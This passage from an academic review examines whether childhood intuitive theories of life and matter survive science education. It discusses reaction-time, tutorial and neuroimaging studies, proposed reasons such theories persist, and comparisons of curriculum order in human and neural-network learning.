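Scans of people who clearly know the science have not resolved this. Liu, Jamshaid and Wang (2024), in *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning*, tested 30 science students who had all passed a test of scientific concepts. They measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull. On counterintuitive statements, the students were slower and less accurate, and they showed more activity in two frontal areas that people also use in inhibition tasks. Because these students knew the science, the study is a better test of experts than the one with adolescents, but its argument still depends on reverse inference.

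Slow or mistaken answers don't on their own show that people are suppressing a childhood theory. In *Overcoming the more measurements, the better intuitive heuristic in physics data evaluation* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025), 30 physics undergraduates judged the quality of sets of measurements. They made more mistakes when the larger set was not the better one, which looks like interference from the rule that more measurements are better. But students may well have learned this rule in physics lessons, where teachers tell them to repeat their measurements. Apparently, a rule learned late can interfere with correct answers in the same way as one learned early.

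The best behavioural evidence for suppression may come from negative priming. If a person has to suppress an idea in one problem, they should be slower to use it in the next. In arithmetic word problems, "more than" often means that one should add, but sometimes one has to subtract. Brookman-Byrne and colleagues describe an experiment in which children, adolescents and adults were slower to solve a problem where "more than" meant adding if they had just solved one where it meant subtracting. A lack of knowledge is hard to blame because the second problem was easy, but some of the delay could come from switching between methods. The idea that "more than" means adding is also a shortcut for solving exercises rather than a theory of how the world works.

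Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite a related experiment in which mathematics experts also showed negative priming, but less strongly than other people. If negative priming measures suppression, practice seems to reduce how much suppression people need.

### Pictures and a seven-minute lesson

If the conflict depends on which answer people have most recently thought about, help given just before they respond should be able to reduce it. Shtulman and Young tried this in two experiments with true-or-false statements about life and matter. They reasoned that if the help led people straight to the scientific answer, people would become both more accurate and faster. If both answers still came to mind and the help only made people choose the right one more often, they would become more accurate but would still be slow.

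In the first experiment, 100 undergraduates each judged 480 statements. Between statements, one group saw scientific images for two seconds, such as diagrams with an arrow for the force of weight. Another group saw everyday images, such as dumbbells and bathroom scales, and a third saw only a cross. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* (Shtulman and Meller), gives average accuracies of 88% with scientific images, 86% with only a cross and 84% with everyday images.

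The scientific images did not make people faster. Shtulman and Young calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found that the data were about 50 times more likely if the images had no effect on speed than if they had one. The lag was shorter in the group that saw everyday images than in the group that saw no images (103 milliseconds, compared with 140). This is surprising because one would expect pictures of dumbbells to strengthen the everyday idea of weight and so increase the conflict. Shtulman and Young suggest that people without images thought for longer because they had no hint about which meaning to use. If they are right, part of the lag comes from interpreting the question, as in the double-meaning explanation of "air has weight".

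It is also unclear whether the scientific images helped with the conflict. If they did, they should have improved accuracy mainly on counterintuitive statements, but the statistical test found no reliable difference of this kind. The images may have reminded the students of a science class and so made them pay more attention. Shtulman and Young doubt this because everyday images did not lower accuracy in their later analysis, although Shtulman and Meller had concluded from the earlier analysis that everyday images did lower it. The total difference was four percentage points, which is small enough for a change in statistical method to change the conclusion.

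The second experiment gives a much clearer result. In it, 138 undergraduates each judged 240 statements, took a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter, and then judged 240 new statements. The tutorials used text, images and videos to explain the science and argue directly against the intuitive theory. The one on life, for example, pointed out that algae are alive although they don't seem to move by themselves, and that comets are not alive although they do. Every student was tested on both subjects, so the subject without a tutorial showed how much they improved through practice.

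The students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92% in the subject they had just studied. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 in that subject, but did not shrink in the other. The second set of statements was about new things, so the students could not have been repeating answers memorised from the first.

The tutorial had no such effect on speed. Students answered counterintuitive statements 166 milliseconds faster after the tutorial in the subject they had studied, and 178 milliseconds faster in the one they hadn't. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that the tutorial gave them an advantage of more than about 13 milliseconds, small compared with the overall lag of 120 milliseconds. The lag fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds over the session, but it had begun to shrink before the tutorial, as people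 got used to the task.

The averages include only correct answers, but this probably did not hide a real improvement, because Shtulman and Young got the same results when they included the wrong answers. The check was needed because students got more of the difficult statements right after the tutorial, and if they answered these slowly, the slow answers could have hidden an improvement on the rest.

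Even so, the result doesn't show that two theories were still competing. A student who has just learned that every gas is matter and all matter has weight may have to work through both facts before agreeing that fog has weight. New knowledge is often slow to use, even when it conflicts with no earlier theory. Telling the two explanations apart would again require a comparison with equally unfamiliar facts that contradict no intuition.

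### The same lesson for children

The 142 children in Young and Shtulman's study took similar tutorials and showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose by 9.4 percentage points in the subject they had studied, with a larger gain for matter than for life. They took 260 milliseconds longer to respond to counterintuitive statements than to intuitive ones. This lag shrank during the session, but the tutorial did not reliably affect how much it shrank.

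The children also answered nine trick questions, such as "What do cows drink?", which measure how readily someone questions their first answer. Those who did well were more accurate before the tutorial. They also gained more from it, even when the researchers controlled for age. They responded faster overall, but their lag on counterintuitive statements was no smaller than other children's. A habit of checking first answers seems to help children learn and apply the science without making the scientific answer come to mind sooner.

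A group that included children as young as five also showed this lag. As a share of total response time, the children's lag was about the same size as the adults', or slightly smaller. If years of schooling gradually reduced the conflict, we would expect the adults' share to be clearly smaller. But many of the children were only beginning to learn the science, so their slow answers may reflect uncertainty more than the adults' do.

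### Teaching pupils to pause

One can teach people to distrust their first answer instead of teaching them the science again. A computer programme called Stop & Think gives primary school pupils counterintuitive problems in science and maths and makes them wait before they answer. In a large trial in English schools, published in 2019, pupils who used the programme made slightly more progress in science than pupils who had their usual lessons. The gain in maths was smaller and less certain.

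This suggests that some pupils know more than their first answers show. But the pupils also spent extra time on science and maths problems, so the pausing may not have been what helped. Even a large gain would not have meant that the intuitive theory was gone, because the programme trains pupils to catch the wrong answer, and a written test can't show whether that answer still comes to mind. Dumontheil and colleagues note that the programme's designers put the training inside science and maths lessons because inhibition may be specific to a subject, which would also fit the poor match between tasks in their own scans.

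### Correct first answers

The psychologist Wim De Neys has challenged the assumption behind everything so far, that the intuitive answer comes first and the correct one has to overcome it. In his experiments, people answer the same problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, under a strict deadline and often while remembering a pattern of dots, which makes it difficult to reason. Then they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. If people reach correct answers by correcting their intuitions, those who end up right should usually have been wrong at first, but many of them were right the first time.

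A well-known problem of this kind says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10,$$

so $x = 0.05$ and the ball costs 5 cents. In training studies, researchers briefly explain why the tempting answer is wrong. Afterwards, many people who used to get such problems wrong give the right answer immediately, even under the deadline. A few minutes of teaching can therefore change a first answer, which seems to contradict Shtulman and Young's conclusion that teaching doesn't remove the conflict.

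The two kinds of study contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. In De Neys's account, a person can have a correct and an incorrect intuition at the same time, and the stronger one becomes the first answer. Training could make the correct intuition the stronger one while the incorrect one still slows the answer. Shtulman and Young's students also gave more correct answers after a few minutes of teaching, but they didn't get any faster relative to the subject they hadn't studied.

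The experiments also concern different kinds of knowledge. De Neys's evidence comes mainly from puzzles in logic, probability and arithmetic. Adults already know the arithmetic needed for the bat-and-ball problem, and one explanation covers every puzzle with the same structure. Nothing in daily life reinforces the wrong answer that the ball costs 10 cents. By contrast, someone who learns that air has weight has to change what they mean by weight, while the bags they lift still feel no heavier with air in them. Childhood theories of matter may therefore be harder to override than a misreading of a puzzle.

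Still, these experiments show that people can reach a correct answer without first having to correct a wrong one. A physicist might have had so much practice that the scientific answer comes to mind as quickly as the naive one, or before it. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues mention this possibility, citing De Neys, and acknowledge that their scans can't distinguish it from better suppression or a weaker naive idea. Researchers could help settle this by using the two-response method with taught science. If biologists' first answer under a strict deadline was that moss is alive, the childhood answer would no longer be their default, though it might still be somewhere in their minds.

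### A few minutes and many years

A seven-minute tutorial can show that teaching improves accuracy before it improves speed, but not that speed never improves. People often need a lot of practice before they can use a new rule without thinking about it, and the students had almost none. Shtulman and Young suggest that conflict may be "an inevitable byproduct" of having two ways of representing the same thing, but their experiments are too short to show that it is inevitable.

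Evidence about years of practice has to come from comparisons between people. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite a study by Potvin and Cyr in which science teachers were faster and more accurate than pupils of any age at judging which objects would sink. This suggests that the naive idea loses some of its influence, although adults are faster than children at most things. The physicists with doctorates show that a lag can remain after decades of work in a field. But physicists spend little of that time judging whether simple sentences are true, so their careers may have given them less of the relevant practice than one would think.

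A better test would extend the tutorial over several months. People could practise counterintuitive and intuitive statements equally often, and researchers could test them on things that had not come up in training, so that memorised answers wouldn't help. If the lag stayed the same, it would be much harder to blame on a lack of practice. If it disappeared, the conflict would not be inevitable, but the childhood theory might remain and be overridden too quickly to cause a measurable delay.

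## Why an early theory might survive

If educated adults do keep their childhood theories, we can't tell from the studies of children and adults so far whether they keep them because they learned them first. These studies compare intuitive theories with school science, and the two differ in much more than when people learn them. Intuitive theories are also simpler, people use them more often, many of them still give useful answers, and some may rest on expectations that babies have from birth. Any of these differences could explain why a theory lasts, and researchers can't isolate the effect of order by randomly assigning some children to learn Newton's laws before they have any experience with falling objects.

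The belief that heavier things fall faster is a good example of how hard it is to separate these causes. An object falling through air accelerates at

$$a = g - \frac{D}{m}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $D$ is the drag of the air and $m$ is the object's mass. Without air, $D$ is zero and everything accelerates equally. In air, two balls of the same size and speed meet the same drag, which slows the lighter one more. If someone drops a table-tennis ball and a steel ball of the same size from 2 metres, a rough calculation puts the table-tennis ball about 16 centimetres above the floor when the steel one lands. Leaves and sheets of paper lag much further behind.

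A child who expects the heavier thing to land first will therefore often be right. The belief fails in a vacuum and for things like stones, which land almost together whatever they weigh. Sommeillier and Quinlan (2018) describe knowledge as a model together with a "domain of validity", the range of cases in which the model works. On that description, the child has a usable rule but applies it too widely.

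### Entrenchment

An early theory might last because people use it to interpret whatever they learn next. A pupil who believes that heavier things fall faster may see a small stone and a large one land together and decide that the drop was too short for the difference to show. In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) describes this problem, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson calls the assimilation paradox: learners can only make sense of evidence against their theory by using that theory.

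People also base other beliefs on the early theory. A pupil may use "heavier things fall faster" to explain why hail hurts more than snow, and would lose that explanation by giving up the theory. Ohlsson (2013) mentions similar ideas in *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation*, from the psychologist Milton Rokeach and the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who both thought that evidence mostly changes peripheral beliefs and seldom changes central ones.

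The best evidence for entrenchment comes from classrooms. Teachers often begin with a demonstration that contradicts what pupils expect. According to Potvin, this works better than simply presenting the science, but critics have found that it mainly helps students who already know the most. Weaker students may have no other theory with which to understand the demonstration. Potvin also cites Cormier, who traced some college students' misconceptions about chemistry to imprecise or mistaken teaching at school. Earlier learning can evidently get in the way of later learning, although these ideas didn't come from early childhood.

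Entrenchment is a better explanation of why people have trouble accepting Newton's laws than of why the old belief would survive in someone who has accepted them. A physicist explains how hail falls with forces and drag, so nothing important should still depend on the childhood belief. And if the physicist had rebuilt that belief into the new theory, as the replacement view implies, it could not have survived intact.

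If entrenchment is the main cause, the order in which people learn ideas should affect which ones they keep, even when nothing else differs. Children who somehow learned that all things fall at the same rate, and only later encountered air, should keep the first idea and treat drag as a correction to it. Among beliefs of the same age, those that support more other beliefs should be harder to change. Potvin recommends teaching science as early as possible, and entrenchment would be a good reason to do so.

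### Continued reinforcement

Another possibility is that people keep the childhood theory because it still works. Vosniadou and Skopeliti trace naive physics to everyday experience and lay culture, both of which continue to influence people after they start school. Adults still see stones fall faster than leaves. They say that prices "fell like a stone", and even astronomers talk about the sunrise. If so, how early someone learned the belief would matter less than how often they still use it.

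Shtulman and Lombrozo think lasting usefulness is the most promising explanation, though they allow that different theories may survive for different reasons. One of their examples is the home thermostat, which only switches the heating on and off to reach the chosen temperature. Many people think it works like a tap, so that a higher setting heats the room faster. This mistaken theory is often good enough for running a house. Nobody forms a theory of thermostats in infancy, so a mistaken theory can evidently last without being formed especially early. But many of these people may never have learned how a thermostat works, so the example doesn't show that usefulness preserves a theory after people learn a better one.

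Another of their examples fits that case better. Most adults have learned that the earth is round, but in a study by Carbon, participants' estimates of the distances between cities fitted a flat earth better than a round one. Flat maps and ordinary travel could keep people using the flat picture. According to the title of Carbon's report, the effect occurs when people lack personally significant experiences of the earth's roundness. If so, such experiences can weaken an intuitive picture that survives schooling.

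The same should be true of falling objects. People could spend an hour a day for several months in a virtual world without air, where feathers and hammers fall at the same speed. If everyday experience maintains the old belief, these people should make fewer mistakes about falling objects when hurried, however early they learned the belief. If the belief is entrenched, the virtual world should make less difference. Shtulman and Harrington found that older adults still had the lag. Reinforcement could explain this, because those adults had also had four more decades of everyday experience, but so could a theory that never fades.

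It is also unclear what everyday life reinforces. Watching a leaf fall supports both the general belief that heavier things fall faster and the narrower belief that leaves fall slowly. As diSessa would expect, someone could learn a lot about how leaves, paper and stones fall without ever having a general theory about weight.

### Innate foundations

Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey have argued that infants begin with core knowledge, a small set of innate concepts, such as object, agent and number, supplied by systems of perception. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. For example, they tend to look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid barrier than when it stops. If core knowledge stays the same throughout life, a childhood theory that grows directly out of it might last for that reason.

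This is most plausible for theories of life. Zaitchik and Solomon's explanation of why patients with Alzheimer's disease call the sun alive relies on an early disposition to see self-moving things as agents. It is less plausible for theories of falling objects. A baby can expect a shelf to stop a ball without knowing which of two balls will reach the shelf first. The idea that weight affects how fast a ball falls probably has to come from experience, such as feeling a heavy ball press harder on the hand.

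Shtulman and Lombrozo object that many intuitive theories use concepts no newborn has. The childhood theory of the night sky needs the concept of a planet, and the intuitive theory of evolution needs the concept of a species. Scientific theories also build on core knowledge, so it isn't obvious why core knowledge should preserve only the intuitive ones. Shtulman and Lombrozo also doubt that the brain, which prunes unused connections, would keep an obsolete theory. That argument is weaker against the survival of core knowledge itself, because adults use core knowledge all day to follow objects and recognise people.

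Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Intuitive theories might survive because they belong to the fast system, which lessons barely affect. Shtulman and Lombrozo reply that intuitive theories have their own logic and often resemble the theories of early scientists. Aristotle, for instance, argued at length that heavier bodies fall faster. But a belief can be both automatic and well argued, so the resemblance doesn't rule out a role for the fast system.

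If innate foundations preserve intuitive theories, people everywhere should keep much the same ones, whatever they learned first. An arbitrary rule should not last similarly, even if children learn it very early. Some results count against this as a general explanation. Preschoolers did better on the curved-tube problem than older children, so the error can't simply be present from birth. Physics students' answers also suffered interference from the rule that more measurements are better, which nobody thinks is innate.

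### Competition by context

Adults may also keep two theories because they use them in different situations. Shtulman and Lombrozo compare this to people who speak several languages and go back to a weaker one for tasks they first learned in it. Someone clearing leaves might use weight to predict which of two things will land first, but use Newton's laws to answer the same question in a physics exam.

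In Ohlsson's model of competing theories, called resubsumption, a learner first develops a new theory about things they have no other theory for, and then notices that it also covers things they used to explain with an old theory. For example, a student might learn about air resistance from cycling and parachutes, and later realise that it explains why a leaf falls more slowly than a stone. The two theories then compete to explain leaves until the student adopts the more useful one. *Contrasting Ohlsson's Resubsumption Theory With Chi's Categorical Shift Theory* (Chi and Brem, 2009) compares this with Chi's account, in which people misunderstand a phenomenon because they have put it in the wrong basic category.

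In Ohlsson's version of the competition, each belief has a cognitive utility, a number that reflects how well it has served so far. He takes the mathematics from ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of the mind, where it applies to rules for action. If several rules fit a situation, the probability of using rule $i$ is its share of their total utility:

$$P(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

After the person uses the rule, its utility moves part of the way towards the reward $R$ that it earned:

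$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \alpha (R - u_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose that years of dropping things have given "the heavier one lands first" a utility of 0.9, while the Newtonian rule starts at 0.1. The student will use the new rule only 10% of the time. If it always earns a reward of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it needs 21 successful uses to catch up. Because the student so often uses the old rule instead, these 21 uses will take about 63 occasions on average, assuming the old rule stays at 0.9.

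People would never use a new rule whose utility started at zero. Anderson's model avoids this by raising a rule's utility each time people re-create it. *Belief Revision* (2011), a chapter of Ohlsson's book on learning, applies the same idea to beliefs, proposing that people become more confident in a belief when an action it guided succeeds.

These equations give the old rule a head start, but in the long run each rule's utility depends on its rewards, regardless of which came first. The equations also suggest that an old rule could survive without any reinforcement, because its utility changes only when the person uses it. Ten failures in a row would reduce a utility of 0.9 to about 0.31, but if the student then stopped using the rule, it would stay there indefinitely. A teacher who gets pupils to avoid using the old rule may therefore weaken it less than one who lets them use it and see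 it fail.

### Prevalence and priming

Potvin suggests replacing the term "conceptual change" with "conceptual prevalence". On this version of coexistence, teaching affects how often each idea prevails. This would explain why pupils who answer correctly one day may soon return to the old mistake. They still have the old idea, and the lesson gave the new one only a temporary advantage. Potvin also expects pupils to relearn the new idea faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call savings. If so, the relapse doesn't mean that they have forgotten the lesson, and a test given just after the lesson will overstate its lasting effect.

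Friedman and Goldwater (2019), in *Simulating Explanatory Coexistence*, built a computer program in which the situation determines which explanation is used. They based it on a study by Legare and Gelman, who asked people in South Africa to explain how someone in a story had caught HIV. Between 60% and 70% of participants used both biological and supernatural causes in some way, and participants tended to mention whichever kind the story had brought to mind.

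The program has ten pieces of causal knowledge, including infection through blood and harm through witchcraft. It retrieves those that overlap most with the story, works backwards from the illness to possible causes, and scores each explanation. Using a fact from the story adds 10 points, an extra assumption subtracts 10, and each piece of causal knowledge subtracts 1. A general belief for or against a type of cause adds or subtracts 100.

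When the story mentioned infected blood, the program chose infection through blood as the explanation. When it mentioned a witchcraft practitioner, the program chose witchcraft. When it included both a practitioner and a sexual encounter, the program's explanation was that witchcraft led to sexual transmission. Friedman and Goldwater changed only the story in these runs, so a different situation is enough to produce a different explanation from the same knowledge. However, they gave the program both kinds of knowledge at the start, so their results can't explain why people would keep both. The program also has no learning history, so the order in which ideas were learned and how useful they were can't affect the result. Friedman and Goldwater did not model response times.

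Evidence from pupils is limited. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* (Hartelt and Martens, 2024) describes an earlier study in which students were taught when an intuitive idea, such as explaining something by its purpose, is appropriate. They later used fewer intuitive ideas and more scientific ones when answering scientific questions. Students who checked their own answers for intuitive ideas later used more scientific ideas, but no fewer intuitive ones. Learning where an idea applies seems to have helped, although students may only have learned which answers biologists reject.

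If people choose between theories by context, changing the situation should change their answer even if they learn nothing new. A question about a conker and a leaf in a park should bring out the old belief more than one about a hammer and a feather on the moon. Practice with Newton's laws in a laboratory might have little effect on what people say in the park. But this only explains how people choose between theories, and they could have kept the old one for any of the reasons above.

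### Teaching two rules in opposite orders

To separate the effect of the order of learning from the other causes, experimenters would need rules that people have never met. In a computer game, for example, one rule could be that blue pellets fall faster than yellow ones, and the other that round pellets fall faster than square ones. The experimenters would first check that people learn both rules equally quickly and answer equally fast using either.

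Half the players would learn the colour rule and then the shape rule, and the other half would learn them in the opposite order. Both groups would practise each rule equally often. In the second stage, only the second rule would earn points. Some weeks later, everyone would apply the second rule under a short deadline to pellets for which the two rules give different answers. A comparison group that had learned only the second rule would show how many mistakes people make on these pellets without having learned the first.

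Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Expected mistakes under the deadline |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Both groups lean towards whichever rule they learned first |
| Continued reinforcement | The first rule has little influence, because it no longer earns points |
| Innate foundations | Neither invented rule has a lasting advantage |
| Competition by context | The first rule returns mainly when the test resembles the first lessons |

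If players who began with colour made more colour mistakes, and those who began with shape made more shape mistakes, the simplicity of either rule couldn't explain the pattern. But the first rule would also be the only one the players had learned and abandoned. The result might show that abandoned rules last, without showing that being learned first gives a rule an advantage.

A third rule would solve this problem. Players would learn three rules in turn, with different groups learning them in different orders, and only the last would still earn points at the test. If their mistakes followed the first rule more often than the second, the likely reason would be that they learned it first, since they would have practised both equally and learned the second more recently. However, players would spend only a few hours with coloured pellets, while children spend years dropping things, and few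 other beliefs would depend on the rules. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence against entrenchment in real life.

In 2015, Potvin and colleagues published an experiment that comes somewhat close to testing whether it matters which theory is learned first. They compared the usual teaching sequence, which starts by challenging students' misconceptions, with one that first makes sure the scientific idea is available to them. Potvin says the new sequence had some success, so the order of lessons may matter. But the students arrived with their intuitive ideas, so the experiment could change only when the lessons introduced the science, not which theory the students learned first. Laboratory experiments with invented rules can control which rule people learn first, though only for rules that people have known for a short time.

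## People and neural networks trained on comparable tasks

Experimenters can choose what a neural network learns first, retrain it from scratch, and examine its weights afterwards. They could never control a child's learning this closely. Several teams have used these methods to study the order in which people learn things. Some model children's development, and others train people and networks on the same task.

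### Broad patterns before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, modelled how children learn about living things. Their network receives the identity of a living thing, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and has to predict its properties, such as moving, flying or having petals. It is a deep linear network, which means it has more than one layer of weights but only multiplies and adds. This makes it simple enough for mathematicians to work out the whole course of learning exactly.

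The training examples contain patterns, each of which links a group of things to a group of properties. The broadest separates animals, which move, from plants, which don't. Narrower ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which is larger the more of the variation in the examples it accounts for. If the network starts with very small random weights, the amount of a pattern that it has learned by time $t$ is

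$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where $a_0$ is the small amount present at the start and the time constant is set to 1. The amount rises along an S-shaped curve from $a_0$ to $s$, and it is halfway there when

$$t = \frac{\ln(s/a_0 - 1)}{2s}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.01$, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 3 by about $t = 0.95$, and half of a pattern of strength 1 by about $t = 2.30$. At $t = 0.95$, it has learned only 6% of the weaker pattern.

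The delay comes from having two layers. Training adjusts each layer in proportion to the weights in the other, so a pattern grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

While $a$ is close to zero, it grows very slowly, and learning speeds up only once the network has acquired some of the pattern. In a single-layer network, the growth rate is just $s - a$, and both patterns would be half-learned at about $t = 0.7$.

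Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. In this network the simple rules are the broad patterns, so it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues note that children also generally learn broad distinctions first, though the comparison is only qualitative.

Partway through training, the network's prediction that salmon can fly also rises and later falls, although no example taught it that salmon fly. The pattern for animals raises the prediction, because some animals fly, and the pattern that separates birds from fish is still too weak to lower it. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which the children can't have learned from experience.

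Each prediction is a sum with one term for every pattern. To illustrate how a later pattern can outweigh an earlier one, suppose that two patterns of strength 3 and 1 affect an answer in opposite directions:

$$y(t) = 0.1\,a_1(t) - 0.5\,a_2(t)$$

The multipliers are made up, and a positive total means "yes".

| Time | Early pattern | Later pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
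| 1.5 | +0.29 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| 2.5 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

The answer changes from yes to no at about $t = 2.5$, although the early pattern's contribution never shrinks. Removing only the later pattern after that would change the answer back to yes.

The network's early pattern survives later learning, which resembles coexistence, but it survives because it is correct. Salmon are animals, and the network still needs that fact to predict that they move. By contrast, the impetus theory is not part of Newtonian mechanics. The preschooler's rule that living things move by themselves is a closer match to the network's pattern, because it is right about animals.

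Even then, the model does not predict slow or mistaken answers after training, because its terms add up to the right answer. The early pattern would show only if haste or damage weakened the later patterns more than the early one, and the equations do not include the effects of haste or damage.

The model does help account for the effects of typicality, which is one rival explanation of why people are slow to agree that plants are alive. Saxe and colleagues define a thing's typicality as its position on the network's dimension for a category, such as the one that separates birds from fish. A sparrow lies further along this dimension than a penguin and produces a stronger response. A network with no leftover childhood theory could therefore respond less strongly to less typical things, much as people do. But this difference applies to each dimension separately. Once the network has learned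 all the patterns, its combined answers are as accurate for penguins as for sparrows.

### Learning the averages first

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found an even simpler early stage. Near the start of training, their networks gave almost the same answer to every input, and that answer matched the average of all the correct answers. This is the optimal constant solution, the best answer a learner can give if it ignores the input. For example, if one label applied to half of the things in a task and another to an eighth, the optimal constant solution would be to predict 0.5 for the first label and 0.125 for the second every time.

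The team proved that, in their task, a deep linear network with bias terms must learn this solution first. Bias terms are adjustable numbers that contribute to the output whatever the input is. Image-recognition networks also learned the solution first, even without bias terms, when they were trained on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits, which have a lot in common. When the researchers placed different digits in separate parts of a larger image so they no longer overlapped, this early stage disappeared.

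People showed a similar bias when they spent three days learning which pictures of plants went with which planets. Some plants went with more planets than others. Early in training, people too often chose the most common plants for planets where they didn't belong. A second group did the same. Rubruck and colleagues can't say whether the cause in people is more like a bias term or the overlap between the digits.

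They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that trained networks go back to the constant answer on inputs unlike their training data. Here an early solution does return in unfamiliar conditions, but it need not have survived since early training. The constant answer is the average, which is a reasonable guess about anything unfamiliar. A network might give that answer whenever a strange input barely activates the patterns it learned later, regardless of what it learned first. The same doubt applies to the patients with Alzheimer's disease who said the sun was alive.

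### A rule with two exceptions

Some of the same researchers later gave people and networks identical training, trial by trial. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to classify pictures of insects as good or bad. The eight insects covered every combination of two kinds of wings, two body patterns and two kinds of antennae. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them. The other two were exceptions, which people could recognise only by also looking at the other features.

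Each participant had 240 practice trials with feedback, in five blocks of 48, and then 16 test trials without feedback. The researchers trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence of insects that one participant had seen. They chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy, which partly explains why the learning curves are similar.

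All participants saw about 60 exceptions during practice, but in one of three orders. Without a curriculum, every block had the same share of exceptions. In the simple-to-complex order, exceptions were absent at first and made up half of the last block. The complex-to-simple order was the reverse. The researchers then worked out which strategy best fitted each learner's answers at test:

| Order | Exceptions in each block | Rule alone: people | Rule alone: networks | Rule and exceptions: people | Rule and exceptions: networks |
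|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 30.2% | 39.7% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Simple to complex | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 22.2% | 19.4% | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Complex to simple | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 56.9% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The remaining learners answered at random, always gave the same answer or followed some other rule.

Both people and networks showed a simplicity bias. In the first block of the condition without a curriculum, people got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because the rule gives the wrong answer for exceptions. Individual exceptions were no rarer than the other insects in this condition. People probably learned the rule first because it covered more insects.

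The networks resembled people partly for reasons unrelated to the order of training. On average, the share of learners using a given strategy differed by 9 percentage points between people and the networks trained in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the networks among the three orders, the difference rose only to 12 points. Matching the order improved the resemblance reliably but modestly. Even a close resemblance would not show that people and networks learn by the same mechanism.

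The 30.2% of people who still followed the rule alone had not learned the exceptions, like the adult who gets coral wrong because they never learned the biology. They had no second answer to compete with the rule's, so their results are not evidence for coexistence.

### Why ignored features are hard to recover

A learner who attends only to the wings will be right about three quarters of the time. In the networks, this early success comes with compression, in which the hidden layer (between input and output) represents the insects almost entirely by the answer the wing rule gives. The other two features then produce hardly any activity there. Training changes a weight according to the activity passing through it, so the weights for these features change very little, even though using the features would correct the remaining mistakes. Similarly, in the equation for the deep linear network,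 a pattern with $a$ near zero barely grows.

People can have similar trouble, although brains don't learn by this procedure. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people first learned that colour was irrelevant to a task. Some then went through hundreds of trials without noticing that colour had begun to predict every correct answer.

Most people trained in the simple-to-complex order eventually used both the rule and the exceptions, even though the rule never failed in the first block. In the second block, 87.5% followed the rule alone and 6.9% used both. As the exceptions became more common, ignoring the other features led to more errors, and the share using both rose to 70.8% in the fifth block.

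To see what changed inside the networks, the researchers calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all eight insects lie along a single line. The ratio ended at 2.37 in networks trained in the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 in those trained without a curriculum. The difference is small, but networks with higher ratios tended to be more accurate on exceptions ($r = 0.70$).

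Rubruck and colleagues call this process curriculum unlearning. The name could mislead, because learners stop ignoring the other features but do not unlearn the rule, which is still correct for six insects.

The benefit could also have come from recent practice, since half of the last block consisted of exceptions. To check this, the researchers gave every network an extra block with the usual mix. The advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so those networks had done badly mostly because their last block had no exceptions. People did not get an extra block, and a lack of recent practice may explain much of their poor result with that order too.

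People trained in the complex-to-simple order saw the exceptions most often at the beginning, yet more and more of them followed the rule alone as the exceptions became rarer. In this task, an idea's simplicity and continued usefulness seem to have mattered more than whether it came early. However, many of these people may never have learned the exceptions properly, so the result is weak evidence about ideas that people have held for years.

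### Slower answers to the exceptions

The response times are easier to compare with the research on counterintuitive statements. Without a curriculum, people were no slower on exceptions than on other insects in the first two blocks, but they were about 8% slower in the third block and about 11% slower in the fourth and fifth. The delay was largest among people who used both the rule and the exceptions. The delay therefore appeared as people learned the exceptions, which supports the idea that people have no reason to hesitate when they have only one answer.

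However, this also makes such a delay weaker evidence that a childhood theory has survived. Shtulman and Valcarcel's students took about 10% longer on counterintuitive statements, and these participants developed a proportionally similar delay in a session of about 20 minutes. These participants also still had good reason to use the rule. They may have been slow because they had to check two more features, rather than because they had to suppress the rule's answer.

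Testing people under a deadline would not easily distinguish these explanations. With only two possible answers, every mistake on an exception matches the rule, whether the person fell back on the rule or guessed.

### Practice with a simpler rule

In a second experiment, 1,027 people practised on a different set of insects before learning the rule and its exceptions. Some practised a rule based on one feature, and others practised a rule that combined two features, neither of which was useful alone. If early compression makes ignored features harder to recover, the one-feature group should have had more trouble with the exceptions and gained more from the simple-to-complex order.

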